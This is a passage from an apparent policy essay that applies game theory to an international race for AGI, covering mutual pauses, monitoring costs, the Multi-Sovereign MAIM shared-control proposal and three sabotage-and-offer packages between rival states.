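A state has less reason to protect future cooperation if it thinks the next breakthrough will end the contest. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models this possibility as a game between two countries. Each round, they choose between a baseline pace and a faster, riskier one, and AGI may arrive and end the game. The countries don't sabotage each other, but permanent retaliation works in the same way.

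Let *W* be the extra gain a state can expect from having broken the deal if AGI arrives in that round. Let *h* be the harm that a hurriedly built AGI does to each state. With the payoffs from the previous example, their condition for restraint becomes

2*δ*/(1 − *δ*) + *h* > (1 − *δ*)*W* + 4*δ*.

| Extra gain from breaking the deal (*W*) | Shared harm from haste (*h*) | Chance of another round needed for restraint |
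|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 0 | 79% |
| 200 | 0 | 91% |
| 20 | 10 | 50% |

Belief in a decisive breakthrough therefore weakens restraint by making another round seem less likely and by raising the gain from cheating in this one. If B thinks there is a 25% chance that AGI will arrive this year and end the contest, it puts the chance of another round at 75%, which is enough to sustain restraint in the first row but not in the second.

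Shorter rounds can make restraint easier to sustain. If the contest has a 60% chance of ending within a year, a state that reconsiders yearly has a 40% chance of another round, while one that reconsiders monthly has a chance of about 93%. With monthly payoffs one twelfth as large and no shared harm, restraint now holds when *W* is 20, though not when it is 200. This favors small reciprocal steps, as long as each side can detect cheating within the month.

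*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on a state's decision to race for AGI, whereas the last row of the table suggests that fear of such a disaster can restore restraint. In a nuclear standoff, the more damage retaliation would do, the larger the prize must be to justify a first strike. If a first strike has a 90% chance of disarming the enemy, for example, the prize must be worth at least a ninth of that damage. The paper argues that the AGI race is different because the winner faces no retaliation and a state that waits does nothing to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe.

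That assumes the other state will carry on regardless. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a frontrunner can make catastrophe less likely by joining a moratorium if its rival also holds back. Suppose racing doubles the frontrunner's odds of winning, but gives it a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. Suppose also that it would lose 40% of the time under a moratorium. If the gap in value between winning and losing is three times the value of winning, the frontrunner prefers the moratorium only if a catastrophe would be at least twice as bad as winning is good. If an assurance makes losing less frightening and narrows the gap to twice the value of winning, that threshold halves.

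*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, RAND, June 2026) is mostly pessimistic about cooperation. It starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root's later models add destabilising "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and preemptive strikes, and each makes competition and instability worse. He finds possible conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation only when he adds accumulating risks that threaten everyone, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

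Root's result for repeated play can be reconciled with the 50% example, because repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Mutual sabotage in every round is also an equilibrium, however likely the contest is to continue, and two states that have already attacked each other may well settle into it. Root's last model agrees better with Abraham and colleagues, because in both, shared danger is a reason to cooperate.

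### How long restraint could last

A mutual pause in AI development would become harder to maintain over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind the leader and gets most of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If only the leader stops, the follower needs twelve months to catch up, because it has less to copy as the gap narrows. This partly addresses the worry about giving a rival time, since the leader would lose its advantage more slowly than a six-month lead suggests.

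If both sides pause, their computing power keeps growing, so a secret breakout would take less time the longer the pause lasts. After two years, the follower would need only 5.7 months to reach the frozen frontier. Faster breakouts require more monitoring, and in Gan's example, after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

Verified safety research by both countries extends this limit to 25.5 months, because it makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less attractive. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, and the monitoring cost doesn't include the danger of exposing targets. The figures still suggest that safety help can prolong a pause as well as persuade B to accept one. They also suggest that A and B should schedule a review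 well before the limit.

### Multi-Sovereign MAIM

A more ambitious proposal, Multi-Sovereign MAIM, extends the regime that Hendrycks and colleagues described and would rely on shared control instead of promises. States would move most of the computing power for advanced AI to a few monitored sites, where an international organisation would coordinate development for all members and could cut off any that broke the rules. Members would also have remote off-switches, which a minority of perhaps 30% could use together. As a last resort, a state with the means could attack a site by itself, but small members would need others' help to halt development.

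These terms would appeal to B because A would be vulnerable too. If A cheated, B and other members could stop its work, so B wouldn't have to rely on A's assurance alone. A third state that might otherwise attack B's project would have a formal way to object.

But B would have to put its chips in places chosen partly because rivals could attack them with little harm to civilians. In a group of ten, A and two allies could vote to shut the sites down. A higher voting threshold would protect B but make it easier for a bloc to shield a dangerous project. The shutdown switches would not affect chips that a member had hidden.

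Multi-Sovereign MAIM would also take effect too late to influence B's rebuild. The European Coal and Steel Community, which inspired the organisation's early structure, took more than two years to go from a public proposal to working institutions, while B could finish even a cautious rebuild in one year. The proposal would have states warn rivals in advance about when they would intervene, so B might face the threats well before it got the protections. Multi-Sovereign MAIM could be a goal for later negotiations, but A would need simpler terms to bring B into them.

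MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes similar chip tracking but more restraint. The United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts large training runs and dangerous research, possibly for decades. Under Multi-Sovereign MAIM, B would at least share in the development of more advanced AI, so it would probably join for a smaller offer.

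### Three packages

A could continue its attacks while making the offer, pause them, or attack only if B crosses a stated line. The table estimates how much help each package would need to include, using the numbers from the spoiler example, in which the finished project is worth 100.

The first two packages use B's trust levels from the earlier example, where, after an offer, B was 11% confident in A's sincerity if attacks continued and 66% confident if they stopped. The third assumes A has not attacked, so B is 80% confident that compliance will protect it. But B also doubts that A would carry out the threat, so it puts the chance of successful sabotage at 35% instead of 50%.

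| Package | Help needed | What B still doubts | What A still doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks continue with an offer | 525 | Whether complying changes anything | Whether B is hiding its project |
| Attacks pause with an offer | 71 | Whether A will resume after B complies | Whether B is using the pause to finish or harden its project |
| Threat in reserve with an offer | 70 | Where the line is and whether A would act | Whether B will stop at the line |

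The first package fails as a bargain because the help would have to be worth five times as much as the project. A might still prefer it if B were weeks away from a step that A couldn't tolerate. The attacks would then delay B, and any safety research A sent would be a gift that might make an accident less likely.

A pause makes the offer much more believable, but it doesn't solve the commitment problem. B has to reveal something about its testing while A can still attack, and A has to delay its campaign without knowing how B will use the time. Short renewals and early instalments of help limit what either side can lose at each stage, but B still can't know what A's next government will want.

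The third package resembles an argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper by a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The paper distinguishes between the prediction that threats of sabotage will stop the United States from building superintelligence alone and the recommendation that the United States and China advance slowly and safely together while that threat remains.

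The second and third packages need almost the same amount of help here, and small changes to the numbers could put either ahead. A reserve threat gives B less reason to fear that it will suffer even if it complies, but more reason to think it can safely defy A. Keeping the threat ready could also undo some of the reassurance. If B discovers that A has secret access to its data centre, B can't easily tell whether A is preparing for a possible attack or has already begun one.

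If A has already attacked, it can't start with the third package, but it might reach that package after a long pause. By then B would know that A could carry out its threat and would have several months of evidence about whether A keeps its promises.
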